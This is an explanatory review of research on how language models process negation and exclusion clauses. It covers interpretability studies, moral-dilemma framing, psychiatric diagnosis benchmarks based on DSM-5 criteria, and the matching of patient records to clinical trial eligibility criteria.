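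The task's two demands also conflict. If "Paris" is forbidden, no single word correctly completes "The capital of France is ___". Rana suggests "the city on the Seine" as a sensible alternative, but the task allows only one word. A model must therefore either break the instruction by saying "Paris" or follow it with a wrong answer such as "Lyon". High pressure probably coincides with having no good alternative, so part of the rise from 6% to 39% may reflect this conflict rather than a weaker ability to process the "not".

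### Why attention to the forbidden word explains little

Attending more to a forbidden word, such as "Paris", than to "Do not" cannot be what makes the model fail, because the model also does this when it succeeds. Rana measured attention at the point where the answer begins and found this pattern in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. The first version of the study, from January 2026, classified failures without checking how often the same signs appeared in successes. The revised version reruns every experiment with corrected code and makes that check.

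The difference between failures and successes appears in the late layers. Rana used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each of its 28 layers into the probabilities the model would give if it stopped there. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word's probability is near zero in every condition. On high-pressure prompts without the prohibition, it then climbs to 0.94 for those where the model fails once the prohibition is added and 0.93 for those where it succeeds. With the prohibition, it ends at 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes.

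At the last layer, the feed-forward network raises the forbidden word's score and attention lowers it, in both groups. The balance is what differs:

| Effect on the forbidden word's score, last layer | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | +12.4 | +9.7 |
| Attention | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Some gap between the groups is inevitable, because Rana defines a failure as a case where the model outputs the forbidden word, which it can do only if the word's probability is high at the final layer. It is more informative that the two groups look alike without the prohibition and, with it, separate only in the last few layers.

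Activation patching supports this. When Rana replaced the last layer's state with the state from the run without the prohibition, the forbidden word's probability rose by 0.38 in successes, so the original state had carried the prohibition. In failures, replacing a late layer's state lowered the probability, with the largest drop (0.15) at layer 24, as if the prohibition had made the word more likely. But the patching sample drew evenly on all levels of pressure, so it over-represents low-pressure failures, which are rare. In those failures, naming the word usually does raise its probability. At high pressure, even failures show some suppression, averaging 0.19 compared with 0.90 in successes.

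The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of all 624 failures, compared with 13% of successes. This resembles the "white bear" effect in people, who may find a thought harder to avoid after being told to avoid it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports such a rebound in language models right after an instruction not to mention something, and a stronger one when long or meaningful text comes in between. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) finds that a forbidden concept is easier to detect inside a model than one the prompt never mentions, but usually harder to detect than one the prompt simply mentions, which is compatible with a rebound. Someone writing instructions might therefore do better to avoid naming the forbidden word, though Rana did not test any alternative wordings.

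### Models that register the "not" and still answer wrongly

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used prompts of the form "X that is not Y is", such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The researchers wrote 162 questions in four formats each and compared the scores of two candidate answers. Six open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, preferred the right answer on 92 to 97% of the prompts without a negation, but on only 45 to 58% of those with one. Some completions were statements like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

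The models responded to the "not", even though they got only half marks, as they would by guessing between two answers. Adding it shifted the scores towards the right answer in 95 to 98% of the pairs. For example, if "bird" leads "dog" by 5 points for an animal that can fly and by 1 point for an animal that cannot, the negation has shifted the scores towards "dog", but the model still answers "bird".

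Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the failure to attention in the middle-to-late layers, which promotes words that usually go with a term even when "not" comes before it. When they cut off this attention at the final token, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each model, chosen on the same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so this attention explains only part of the failure.

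They also asked how the models process negation when they answer correctly. A model could suppress whatever is Y, or it could build a representation of "not Y" and promote what fits it. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention in the middle layers promoted words such as "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". A language model judge found at least one promoted word of this kind in over 80% of examples, and a suppressed word related to Y in over 30%. One match among the top ten words at any of nine layers was enough to count, which is a low bar, but it was the same for both explanations.

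| | Yoon and colleagues | Rana | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Question with a "not" inserted | One-word answer with the natural word forbidden | Completing "X that is not Y is" |
| Models examined most closely | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B |
| Why the usual answer survives | The correction is too weak, or the usual answer is also the favourite | Late feed-forward networks raise it more than attention lowers it | Attention past the middle layers promotes it |
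| Where alternatives come from | Favourites within the category | Not studied | A representation of "not Y" |

All three studies find that models usually register the "not" but often give the usual answer anyway. They disagree about the cause. Zhou and colleagues think a separate process overrides a negation that the model has handled correctly, whereas Yoon and colleagues think the model handles the negation itself too weakly. Disabling the interfering process would be enough if Zhou and colleagues are right, but on Yoon and colleagues' account the model would need a stronger correction.

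Two studies also report opposite effects of late attention, but the effects occur in different layers of different models. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention around layer 17 of 32 favours the wrong answer, and removing attention much later changes little. In Rana's figures, which come from the very end of another model, attention opposes the wrong answer.

The disagreement about alternatives may come down to the prompts. "Not gas" suggests solids and liquids, which gives a model specific alternatives to represent, whereas "not Madrid" suggests no particular city, so a model that has to name one may default to a city it tends to produce anyway. No one has yet tested both kinds of prompt on the same model. The result may be hard to predict, because *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced sensitivity to negation to a few attention heads, and disabling those heads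 made the model less sensitive on the paper's own prompts but more sensitive on a second dataset.

### Disagreeing with "he should not rob the store"

Hasan and colleagues cite Elkins and Chun (2026) as finding that open models making ethical decisions approved of forbidden actions in 77% of cases when the negation was simple and in 100% when it was compound. The cited study, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, supports a narrower claim.

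Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with a proposal that he should rob the store or, in another version, that he should not. Disagreeing with "should not" counted as endorsing the robbery. Four small open models (1 to 4 billion parameters) endorsed the action in 24% of cases when the proposal used "should" and in 77% when it used "should not". The rate was 100% for proposals such as "not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", but these change more than whether the proposal contains "not".

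Converted back to raw answers, the counts show that the small models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, so they mostly disagreed with both. This is a serious failure to account for the "not", but it looks more like a tendency to reject any sentence about robbery than like approval of robbery.

Human coding supports this. Two annotators read 198 responses from all the models, including 102 that the count had treated as endorsements. They judged that 39 of the 102 were not endorsements, and that in 25 of those the model opposed the action. After this correction, the endorsement rate across all the models was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", so the simple negation lowered it. The answer format probably contributed to the confusion, because models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving reasons. Among the small open models, 31.8%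 of the coded responses gave reasons that contradicted the decision.

Endorsement changed less in larger commercial models. By the uncorrected count, it went from 25% to 34% in the American models and from 37% to 21% in the Chinese ones. Reasoning before answering seems to help. The biggest swing between wordings averaged 47 percentage points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 with it. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models, reports 80% and 97% for the small open models by the same method of counting. It also finds that reasoning helped some model families much more than others.

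As Elkins and Chun point out, none of this tests whether models obey a prohibition. The models were judging a proposal about someone else and had not been forbidden to do anything themselves.

A model's preference for one answer can also look like a problem with negation. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements containing words such as "probably" and "might". They scored each model by its accuracy on questions where "yes" was right or on questions where "no" was right, whichever was lower. Only nine models beat chance, because most favoured one answer regardless of the logic, even on questions with no negation. Accuracy also differed by up to 64 percentage points between ways of negating the same question, such as "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not correct that". English speakers often use the second phrasing to invite a "yes", so a model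 that answers "yes" may be following ordinary usage.

### From one "not" to a clause in a rule

Most of the evidence about what happens inside a model comes from open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the model's internals. The studies ran only behavioural tests on commercial models. Researchers don't yet know whether the mechanisms are the same in much larger models, or in models that write out their reasoning before answering.

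Newer commercial models seem to be getting better at obeying prohibitions, although the scoring can hide the improvement. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes tests in which models had to avoid a particular letter. GPT-5.5 failed 58 times, but 50 of those responses explained that the task was not feasible and happened to use the letter in doing so, which leaves eight genuine violations. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 235 genuine violations, the later Claude 4.7 Opus had 72, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 566.

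A prohibition is evidently much easier to follow when there are other good ways to say the same thing, which one-word answers don't allow. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played Taboo in Italian, describing a word in up to 30 words without using any from a forbidden list. Gemma 3 4B, which repeated the excluded answer 61% of the time in the tests by Yoon and colleagues, kept to the rules in 91.2% of its descriptions. Without the list, only 34.0% of its descriptions would have passed, so the instruction clearly changed what it wrote. The open model gpt-oss-20b complied 97.4% of the time with reasoning on and 72.2% with it off.

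Even so, the tendency to give the usual answer persists in longer work. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed over 99% of the constraints that matched how they would have written the program anyway, but a smaller share of those that went against their defaults. "Use X" also appeared easier to follow than "do not use Y". Rewriting a prohibition as a positive instruction might therefore help, but the study did not test this directly.

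Applying an exclusion clause takes more steps than any of these tasks. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the question itself contains the "not", and the answer to exclude is the one the model would give first. With the refund rule, the model must also notice the exclusion clause and find the fact it depends on before combining the clauses. Experiments on a single "not" are therefore mainly evidence about that last step. A model could interpret every "not" correctly and still refund a clearance lamp because it never checked the label.

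In rules, the meaning of "not" can also be unclear when a fact is missing. If the order record doesn't say whether the lamp was on clearance, one reader may conclude that it wasn't, and another that its status is unknown. Rules that refer to each other make this worse. For example, a shop might give a refund unless the customer gets store credit, and give store credit unless the customer gets a refund. Under one standard system of logic, both the refund and the store credit are undefined. Under a "credulous" reading, the refund follows because it holds in at least one consistent outcome, but under a "skeptical" reading, it does not follow because it fails to hold in all of them.

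Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can follow whichever reading the prompt specifies. The best open model scored between 59 and 74% depending on the reading, and the weakest between 31 and 67%. Shuffling the rules, which makes no logical difference, affected the open models' answers on more than half of the problems. Two frontier models scored 100% on the main test set, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, was nearly perfect except on cases where the right verdict was "undefined", where it scored 81%. The strongest models could therefore combine negated conditions according to a stated reading at this level of complexity. However, a program generated these problems, so the models did not have to search a patient's history or a customer's letter for the fact that triggers the exclusion.

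## Psychiatric diagnosis with criteria that rule a disorder out

Psychiatrists often have to look for facts that would rule a disorder out. Someone who seeks help for depression may not think to mention ten days of feeling unusually well eight years ago, but that episode can change the diagnosis. The rules are in the DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, published in 2013 and revised in 2022 as the DSM-5-TR.

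### How the manual defines depression

For a diagnosis of major depressive disorder, the DSM-5 requires:

- at least five of nine listed symptoms, including either low mood or loss of interest
- at least two weeks in which those symptoms occur together
- significant distress or impairment, for example at work
- no drug or medical condition that accounts for the symptoms
- no psychotic disorder, such as schizophrenia, that explains them better
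- no manic or hypomanic episode at any point in the patient's life

The symptom count, duration and impairment are inclusion conditions, and the rest are exclusion clauses. A manic episode is at least a week of elated or irritable mood and high energy, with symptoms such as needing little sleep, talking very fast and spending recklessly. It is severe enough to disrupt the person's life or put them in hospital. A hypomanic episode is milder and can be as short as four days.

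The clause about mania has an override: it doesn't apply if a drug or a medical condition caused every such episode. Leaving aside the other two exclusions, the rule has the same form as the refund rule:

depression = (symptoms AND duration AND impairment) AND (NOT mania OR a drug or illness caused it).

Suppose a 34-year-old teacher has felt low for three months. She has lost interest in her friends, wakes at four every morning, is always tired, can't concentrate on marking and believes she is failing her pupils. She has six symptoms and has stopped going to work. No drug or illness explains her symptoms. On these facts, she has major depressive disorder.

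At 26, however, she was elated and full of energy for ten days. She slept two hours a night, talked too fast for anyone to follow, put her savings into a business she had thought of that week and ended up in hospital. That was a manic episode, so the correct diagnosis is bipolar I disorder, even though her present symptoms are the same. The diagnosis affects her treatment because antidepressants on their own can set off mania in people with bipolar disorder.

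Now suppose those ten days began when she started high-dose steroids for asthma and ended when she stopped. The override applies, so the diagnosis is again major depressive disorder. Ruling it out because of the steroid episode would be a false exclusion, whereas diagnosing it in the earlier version of the case, where the manic episode was genuine, would be a missed exclusion.

### Testing models on 24,750 invented patients

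*MENTALBENCH* (2026) tests whether models can apply such rules. It uses a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, which a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist helped build and check. The graph covers 23 disorders, 84 symptoms and 87 comparisons between easily confused disorders. Each comparison records what should make a clinician suspect the second disorder and which rule separates the two. For depression and bipolar I, manic symptoms raise suspicion of bipolar I, and the rule is based on whether those symptoms have ever amounted to a manic episode.

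Three language models turned this material into written cases of four kinds, each with four diagnoses to choose from.

| Kind of case | Number | Contents | Right answers | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete chart | 1,725 | A clinician's summary that meets every criterion | 1 | Choose one |
| Partial account | 3,450 | The patient's own words, often with too few symptoms | 1 | Choose one |
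| Ambiguous | 6,525 | A partial account plus a reason to suspect a second disorder | 2 | Choose one or more |
| Resolved | 13,050 | An ambiguous case plus the fact that settles it | 1 | Choose one or more |

In the published example for depression, the complete chart has eight symptoms and the partial account has four. The ambiguous case adds manic symptoms to those four, and both depression and bipolar I count as correct. In the resolved case, the manic symptoms never amounted to an episode, so only depression is correct. Every comparison also has resolved cases that point to the other disorder.

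The researchers tested 22 models from 2025 or earlier. An answer counted as correct only if it contained all the right diagnoses and no others.

| Model | Complete charts | Partial accounts | Ambiguous | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 89.7% | 77.8% | 55.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 92.9% | 84.1% | 52.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 91.9% | 80.8% | 39.8% | 35.0% |
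| GPT-4o (2024) | 74.6% | 80.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 93.9% | 88.2% | 35.2% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 94.4% | 90.4% | 22.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 94.3% | 91.2% | 15.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 71.0% | 88.5% | 9.0% | 77.7% |

Gemma 3 27B scored 92.9% on complete charts but 9.2% on resolved cases. It included the right diagnosis in 96% of the resolved cases, but its answers were usually marked wrong because it added another. The proprietary models added an extra diagnosis less often. When they erred on ambiguous cases, they typically named only one of the two accepted diagnoses.

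The two columns on the right partly measure how many diagnoses a model tends to name. A model that always named both rival diagnoses would get every ambiguous case right and every resolved case wrong, while a model that always named one would get every ambiguous case wrong. A better measure is whether the deciding fact changed how often a model named a second disorder.

It seems to have changed very little for the proprietary models. GPT-5.1 gave exactly the two accepted diagnoses in 22.5% of ambiguous cases. In about 24% of resolved cases, it gave the right diagnosis plus at least one that the case did not support. The corresponding figures are 15% and 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 35% and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures for resolved cases are approximate because they combine two sets of published results that are not fully consistent. These results support the researchers' conclusion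 that the models are poor at judging how many diagnoses the evidence allows.

### What the drop in accuracy measures

Several things besides the exclusion clause change between a complete chart and a resolved case, so the clause alone does not explain Gemma 3 27B's fall from 92.9 to 9.2%. The patient's own account replaces the clinician's summary and leaves out some of the symptoms. Those two changes lower the score by only about 9 points, as the model's score on partial accounts shows. The score drops the remaining 75 points when the case introduces a rival disorder and the instruction changes from "choose one" to "choose one or more". With four options, the new instruction also cuts the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 4 to 1 in 15.

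To check the effect of the instruction, the researchers told the models to choose only one answer on the resolved cases, and all of them performed well. So the deciding fact did affect the models' answers, and they could usually identify which disorder it favoured. But picking the more likely of two diagnoses is easier than ruling one out. A model could rank bipolar disorder first and still treat depression as a second, compatible diagnosis, even though the DSM-5 does not allow both. Psychiatrists aren't told how many disorders a patient has, and many patients have more than one.

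The wrong options also differ because, for complete charts and partial accounts, the researchers removed some that were too hard to tell apart from the right answer. For instance, bipolar I is never an option when the answer is bipolar II, and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) never appears alongside acute stress disorder, which differs from it mainly in duration. This was a sensible way to avoid disputed answers, but it removed some of the closest distinctions from these easier cases.

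The benchmark's evidence that models know the criteria comes from those easier cases, and no one asked the models to state a rule. A model can recognise depression from a chart listing eight symptoms without knowing the clause about mania, so a high score on such charts does not show that it could state that clause. Large models very probably can, since the DSM-5 is so widely discussed, but a small model that fails a resolved case may not know the rule.

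The published scores for unnecessary diagnoses combine missed exclusions, such as keeping depression on the list after a manic episode, with mistakes about inclusion conditions, such as keeping bipolar I when the manic symptoms fell short of an episode.

Some of the answers marked correct are doubtful under the DSM-5. The depression example lists four symptoms, but the diagnosis requires five. The researchers wanted to imitate patients who leave things out, which is realistic, but a model that applies the count strictly would reject the answer marked correct. The problem could be worse for adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to stress. Under the graph's rule, a patient with depressive symptoms after a stressful event has adjustment disorder unless they meet the full criteria for a depressive episode. If a case labelled as depression lists only four symptoms, a model that counts them will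 choose adjustment disorder and be marked wrong. Confusion between these two disorders was among the most frequent errors.

In another published case, a nurse smells decay that no one else can smell and believes that a higher power has chosen her to heal the world. She has these experiences every day, although her low mood comes and goes. In the matching case, they vanish whenever her mood lifts. That difference separates schizophrenia from depression with psychotic features. But the diagnosis given in the first case is schizophrenia, which the DSM-5 allows only after six months of illness, and the nurse has been ill for two.

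The low scores are still meaningful. In a sample that the two experts reviewed, nearly all the resolved cases were rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well they supported the intended diagnosis, so faulty cases could not plausibly explain a score of 9.2%. Faulty cases could, however, explain a good part of the gap between 75% and a perfect score.

The test also put models that do better when they write out their reasoning at a disadvantage, because the prompt told them to reply with letters only. Some models reason privately before they reply, but the results do not show how much that helped. No clinicians took the test, so it is unclear how often they would name both disorders.

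### Ambiguous cases and the opposite error

The researchers say the proprietary models commit to one diagnosis too soon on ambiguous cases, but the wording of the question makes this less certain. The researchers asked the models whether one diagnosis or several were "correct", but the accepted answers were the diagnoses that remained possible. Depression and bipolar I can both remain possible for a patient who can have only one of them, so a model that understood the exclusion perfectly might name only the more likely one. The models also had no option to ask about past episodes, as a psychiatrist would do next.

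In at least one published ambiguous case, a single diagnosis seems better than the accepted pair, schizophrenia and PTSD. The patient believes that a colleague is sending him secret signs of love, and he feels insects under his skin. He never mentions a traumatic event, which PTSD requires. The model that wrote the case was instructed to include one but evidently didn't. The experts' ratings cannot be used to determine how common such cases are, because the rating scale gave the highest scores to cases that pointed to one diagnosis, and an ambiguous case is supposed to point to two.

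*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Coifman, 2026) gives better evidence that models rule out disorders too readily. It had several models screen patients' narratives for anxiety and PTSD. When they wrongly answered that a patient did not have the disorder, their explanations often named the symptoms but also mentioned that the patient was coping, was still functioning or had support from others. Functioning is relevant because the DSM-5 requires distress or impairment, but distress alone is enough, and having supportive friends excludes neither disorder. Coifman warns that such explanations are not direct evidence of a model's internal reasoning, but if they do reflect how the models decided, the models were applying an exclusion clause that isn't in the manual.

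### Turning the criteria into questions

A different approach is to let the model judge individual facts and leave the logic to a program. *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) does this with decision trees from a handbook that accompanies the DSM-5-TR. In a decision tree, each answer determines the next question.

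The study used 93 case descriptions from a DSM-5-TR teaching book and treated the book's diagnoses as the right answers (Dolan, 2026, *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*). It compared two methods on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier. With direct prompting, the model read the case and listed its diagnoses. With decision trees, the model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough, and its answers led to a diagnosis. The researchers used some of the cases to refine these questions and the rest for testing.

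They scored each method on two measures:

sensitivity = right diagnoses given ÷ all diagnoses the patients had

positive predictive value = right diagnoses given ÷ all diagnoses given.

Low sensitivity means the model misses many disorders, and a low positive predictive value means many of its diagnoses are wrong. The trees raised GPT-4o's positive predictive value from 40.4% to 65.3%, while its sensitivity fell from 76.7% to 70.9%. If the patients had 100 disorders between them, direct prompting would find about 77 and add about 113 wrong diagnoses, while the trees would find about 71 and add about 38.

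The preprint of *Integrating Expert Knowledge into Large Language Models* gave slightly different figures for GPT-4o, with positive predictive value rising from 43.3% to 65.3% and sensitivity falling from 77.6% to 71.8%. It also made the loss of sensitivity look smaller. In the published version, sensitivity fell significantly in four of the six experiments, though not in GPT-4o's main one.

The trees take over three of the five steps from the text of a rule to its outcome: bringing up the clause, recognising that it may matter and combining it with the others. The model still has to find the fact and judge whether it satisfies the clause. The improvement therefore suggests that many of the wrong diagnoses came from the three steps that the trees took over. But it can't show which of those steps caused the errors, or how many of the 113 wrong diagnoses were missed exclusions rather than disorders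 whose symptoms were never there. Any method that gives fewer diagnoses also tends to raise the positive predictive value.

Dolan reports that the models also had trouble judging the facts. At first they confused "substance use" with the side effects of medical treatment, and misread "ego-dystonic", a term for thoughts that a person experiences as alien. The first mistake matters especially for exclusions, because many DSM-5 diagnoses depend on whether a drug caused the symptoms. The researchers had to reword their questions until the models interpreted them correctly, so a hospital could not assume that the DSM-5's own wording would work.

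### Asking whether one diagnosis explains another

The same research group then tried a lighter method on four newer models, all from 2025, using 106 cases from the same teaching book (Sarma, 2026, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*). Two of the models, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason before answering. GPT-4.1 does not, and the group switched reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

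Each model first listed its diagnoses. A second prompt then took them two at a time and asked whether the patient needed both, or whether one was better explained by the other. That question resembles the DSM-5's exclusion wording. The check could only remove diagnoses, so the published totals show exactly what it removed.

| Model | Sensitivity, before and after the check | Positive predictive value, before and after | Wrong diagnoses removed | Right diagnoses removed |
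|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77%, 75% | 53%, 63% | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75%, 73% | 57%, 64% | 36 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79%, 77% | 63%, 67% | 19 | 6 |
| o3-pro | 82%, 78% | 76%, 78% | 8 | 9 |

Both the check and using a reasoning model significantly improved the positive predictive value, and neither significantly affected sensitivity. The reasoning models differ from the others in other ways too, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference between them.

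The check removed 54 wrong diagnoses and 3 right ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but for o3-pro it removed slightly more right diagnoses than wrong ones. Sarma describes o3-pro with the check as the best performer overall, but that depends on how one weighs the two measures. F1, a standard score that combines them, is 0.78 for o3-pro without the check and 0.77 with it when calculated from the totals. A reminder about exclusions helps a model that overlooks them, but it can lead a model that already applies most of them to rule out correct diagnoses.

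It is also unclear what the check tested. The published prompt names the two diagnoses but does not include the case, and each prompt ran without the earlier conversation. If the models did not receive the case again, they were judging which of two disorders usually takes precedence, without the patient's history. That would help explain why the check rejected correct diagnoses.

One of the 106 patients had no disorder, but every model diagnosed at least one. The prompt stated that the patient had "one or more" diagnoses, so this error is not strong evidence that the models overdiagnose.

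These scores probably overstate how the models would do in a clinic. Teaching cases give fuller information than most patients do, and they normally include the fact the diagnosis depends on. A casebook entry on the teacher would mention the ten days when she was 26, so the model would not have to ask about them.

### Later models and real interviews

The newest models named in psychiatric studies of this kind are GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025. The tests above have no published results for Gemini 3 Pro or any later model, so the closest evidence comes from different tasks.

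Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns vs. Patients*, gave 16 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, long life-story interviews with seven people in Poland. Three had borderline personality disorder, three had narcissistic personality disorder and one was healthy. The models identified borderline personality disorder 97.9% of the time when it was present, but only 72.7% of their borderline diagnoses were right. They recognised narcissistic personality disorder just 3.5% of the time. Reasoning did not consistently help. The percentages are uncertain because the sample was so small, and the study did not test exclusion clauses. Still, the results suggest that newer models overuse some diagnoses and avoid others. Drożdż and colleagues suspect that the models are biased against calling someone narcissistic.

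Newer models seem better at finding the facts on which a rule depends. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, from July 2026, ten models read transcripts of three simulated interviews and rated 100 possible symptoms. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most accurate, at 72%, and did better than about 64% of the 108 early-career clinicians, who watched the full recordings. The clinicians tended to infer symptoms that weren't there, while the models more often answered "not assessable", even for symptoms that a transcript can reveal (19.4% of ratings, against 11.4% for the clinicians). So models do withhold judgement when the answer format allows it, which it did not for the ambiguous cases in *MENTALBENCH*.

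## Treatment guidelines and trial criteria applied to patient records

Clinical trials publish lists of who can and cannot take part, so their exclusion clauses are already separate from their inclusion conditions. A trial of a diabetes drug might accept adults with type 2 diabetes and exclude anyone who is pregnant, has liver disease or has had a stroke in the past six months. Hospital staff compare these lists with patients' records by hand, which is slow, and researchers have been testing whether language models can do it for them.

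*OWL model of clinical trial eligibility criteria compatible with partially-known information* expresses the rule for a whole trial as

eligible = (I₀ AND I₁ AND …) AND NOT (E₀ OR E₁ OR …).

A patient must meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criteria. Nothing overrides this rule, but a criterion can contain its own exception, such as "cancer in the past five years, except treated skin cancer".

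### Judging one criterion at a time

*Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes TrialGPT, a system that ran mainly on a 2023 version of GPT-4. Each request gives the model a patient's note, a description of the trial and either the inclusion or the exclusion criteria. For each criterion, the model explains how the note bears on it, identifies the relevant sentences and chooses a label. The labels for an inclusion criterion are "included", "not included", "not enough information" and "not applicable". For an exclusion criterion, the first two become "excluded" and "not excluded". A later step combines the labels into a score for the trial.

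It would be simpler to use "met" and "not met" for everything, but then "the patient does not meet this exclusion criterion" would mean that the patient can take part, as far as that criterion goes. Double negatives like this are easy to get backwards, and the way people write criteria makes it worse. Jin and colleagues give three wordings that all serve to keep pregnant patients out of a trial:

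| Wording in the exclusion list | Is it true of a pregnant patient? | Can she take part? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pregnancy" | Yes | No |
| "The patient should not be pregnant" | No, she is pregnant | No |
| "Pregnant patients will be excluded" | It describes the trial, so it is true whoever the patient is | No |

Suppose a model compares the second wording with a pregnant patient's record and returns "not met". If the next program treats "not met" as "not excluded", the trial will accept her. The exclusion would be missed even though the model interpreted both the record and the sentence correctly.

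Labels that name the outcome avoid this ambiguity. The system in *TrialMatchAI* (2025) labels exclusion criteria "violated" or "not violated". He, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept "met" in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* but told the models that an exclusion criterion is met when the exclusion applies, not when the patient is eligible. Jin and colleagues present the ambiguity as a reason for their choice of labels, not as an experimental result, so it is unclear how many errors it causes. A CancerNetwork commentary (2026) on one matching system attributes 18% of errors to ambiguity and negation combined, and 28% to missing structured data.

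### When the record doesn't mention a condition

Doctors normally record a stroke, so if a 58-year-old's record doesn't mention one, he probably hasn't had one. The same record may not mention hepatitis B simply because nobody tested him. A model that treats both conditions as absent is therefore probably right about the stroke but has little basis for ruling out hepatitis B.

Guessing that a patient doesn't have a condition has opposite effects on exclusion and inclusion criteria. If a trial excludes people with hepatitis B, the guess lets the patient in, but if a trial of a hepatitis drug requires the infection, the same guess keeps him out. A model that consistently guesses this way can therefore miss exclusions and also wrongly reject patients under inclusion criteria.

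He and colleagues measured how often models guess. They gave Qwen Flash, a 2026 model, 322 yes-or-no questions about hospital notes from a database called MIMIC-III. The notes did not contain enough information to answer 142 of them, and "insufficient information" was one of the options, but Qwen Flash gave a definite answer to 128 of these. When given questions about the same record together, it answered "not met" about 75% of the time and "met" about 15%, so it mostly treated missing information as a "no". One question was about visual symptoms before admission. The note described a neurological examination in hospital but did not establish whether the patient had had such symptoms earlier, and Qwen Flash answered that the patient had not.

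The other model in the comparison, JEV, chooses between options without writing any text. It gave a definite answer to only 61 or 62 of the same 142 questions, depending on how He and colleagues grouped them. But on criteria from the TrialGPT data that had a definite answer, JEV chose "insufficient information" or its equivalent in about 80 of 495 cases, compared with about 25 for Qwen Flash. A hospital would get fewer unfounded answers from JEV than from Qwen Flash, but more unnecessary requests to check the record.

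Reasoning before answering did not clearly help Qwen Flash. With reasoning, the model gave 19 more correct labels overall on the TrialGPT data but lost six correct judgements that information was missing. Grouping the questions mattered more in a third dataset, which had 30 questions with insufficient information, all about the same heart measurement. Qwen Flash gave a definite answer to 18 of them when asked each one separately, but to only five when asked them alongside other questions about the same patient. He and colleagues ran each version once, so some of that difference could be chance.

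*A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) lists premature decisions, made when a criterion requires more information, as a type of reasoning error. Whether a decision is premature depends on the policy for missing information, which differs between studies. The TrialGPT data let a model infer that a serious condition is absent if a doctor would normally have recorded it. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (Claessens, Simon and colleagues, 2026) resolved every gap in the patient's favour by counting an unclear inclusion criterion as met and an unclear exclusion criterion as not met. If a record doesn't mention hepatitis B, the answer "no hepatitis B" could therefore be correct in that study and wrong in a test that expects "insufficient information".

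Resolving a record's gaps in the patient's favour makes sense for a first screening, because someone will check the patient again before enrolment, but it would be dangerous as the final decision. *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (2025) does not settle when a system should call a criterion unmet instead of unknown. Staff who used that pipeline were often reluctant to declare a patient ineligible without checking for themselves.

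*SatIR* (2026) describes a system that turns a trial's exclusion criteria into a separate program, with a true-or-false variable for each fact, such as whether the patient currently has diabetes. Even with formal logic, someone has to decide whether to set a disease's variable to false or leave it unassigned when the patient's record doesn't mention the disease.

### Do models do worse on exclusion criteria?

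Studies that score inclusion and exclusion criteria separately do not show a clear weakness on exclusions. Three physicians checked GPT-4's output in TrialGPT on 1,015 patient-criterion pairs from 53 patients. The model correctly labeled 89.9% of inclusion criteria and 85.9% of exclusion criteria. The individual physicians scored 87.6% to 91.6% on inclusion criteria, measured against the answers they later agreed on.

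GPT-4 was right every time the correct label was "excluded", so missed exclusions don't explain the four-point difference. Its errors came from confusing "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable". Confusing "not excluded" with "not applicable" often has no effect on the patient. For example, a man can join a trial whether its pregnancy criterion is labelled "not applicable" or "not excluded".

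That perfect score came from patient notes averaging only 89 words, so the model hardly had to search for the excluding fact. The physicians were reviewing GPT-4's explanations and labels, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

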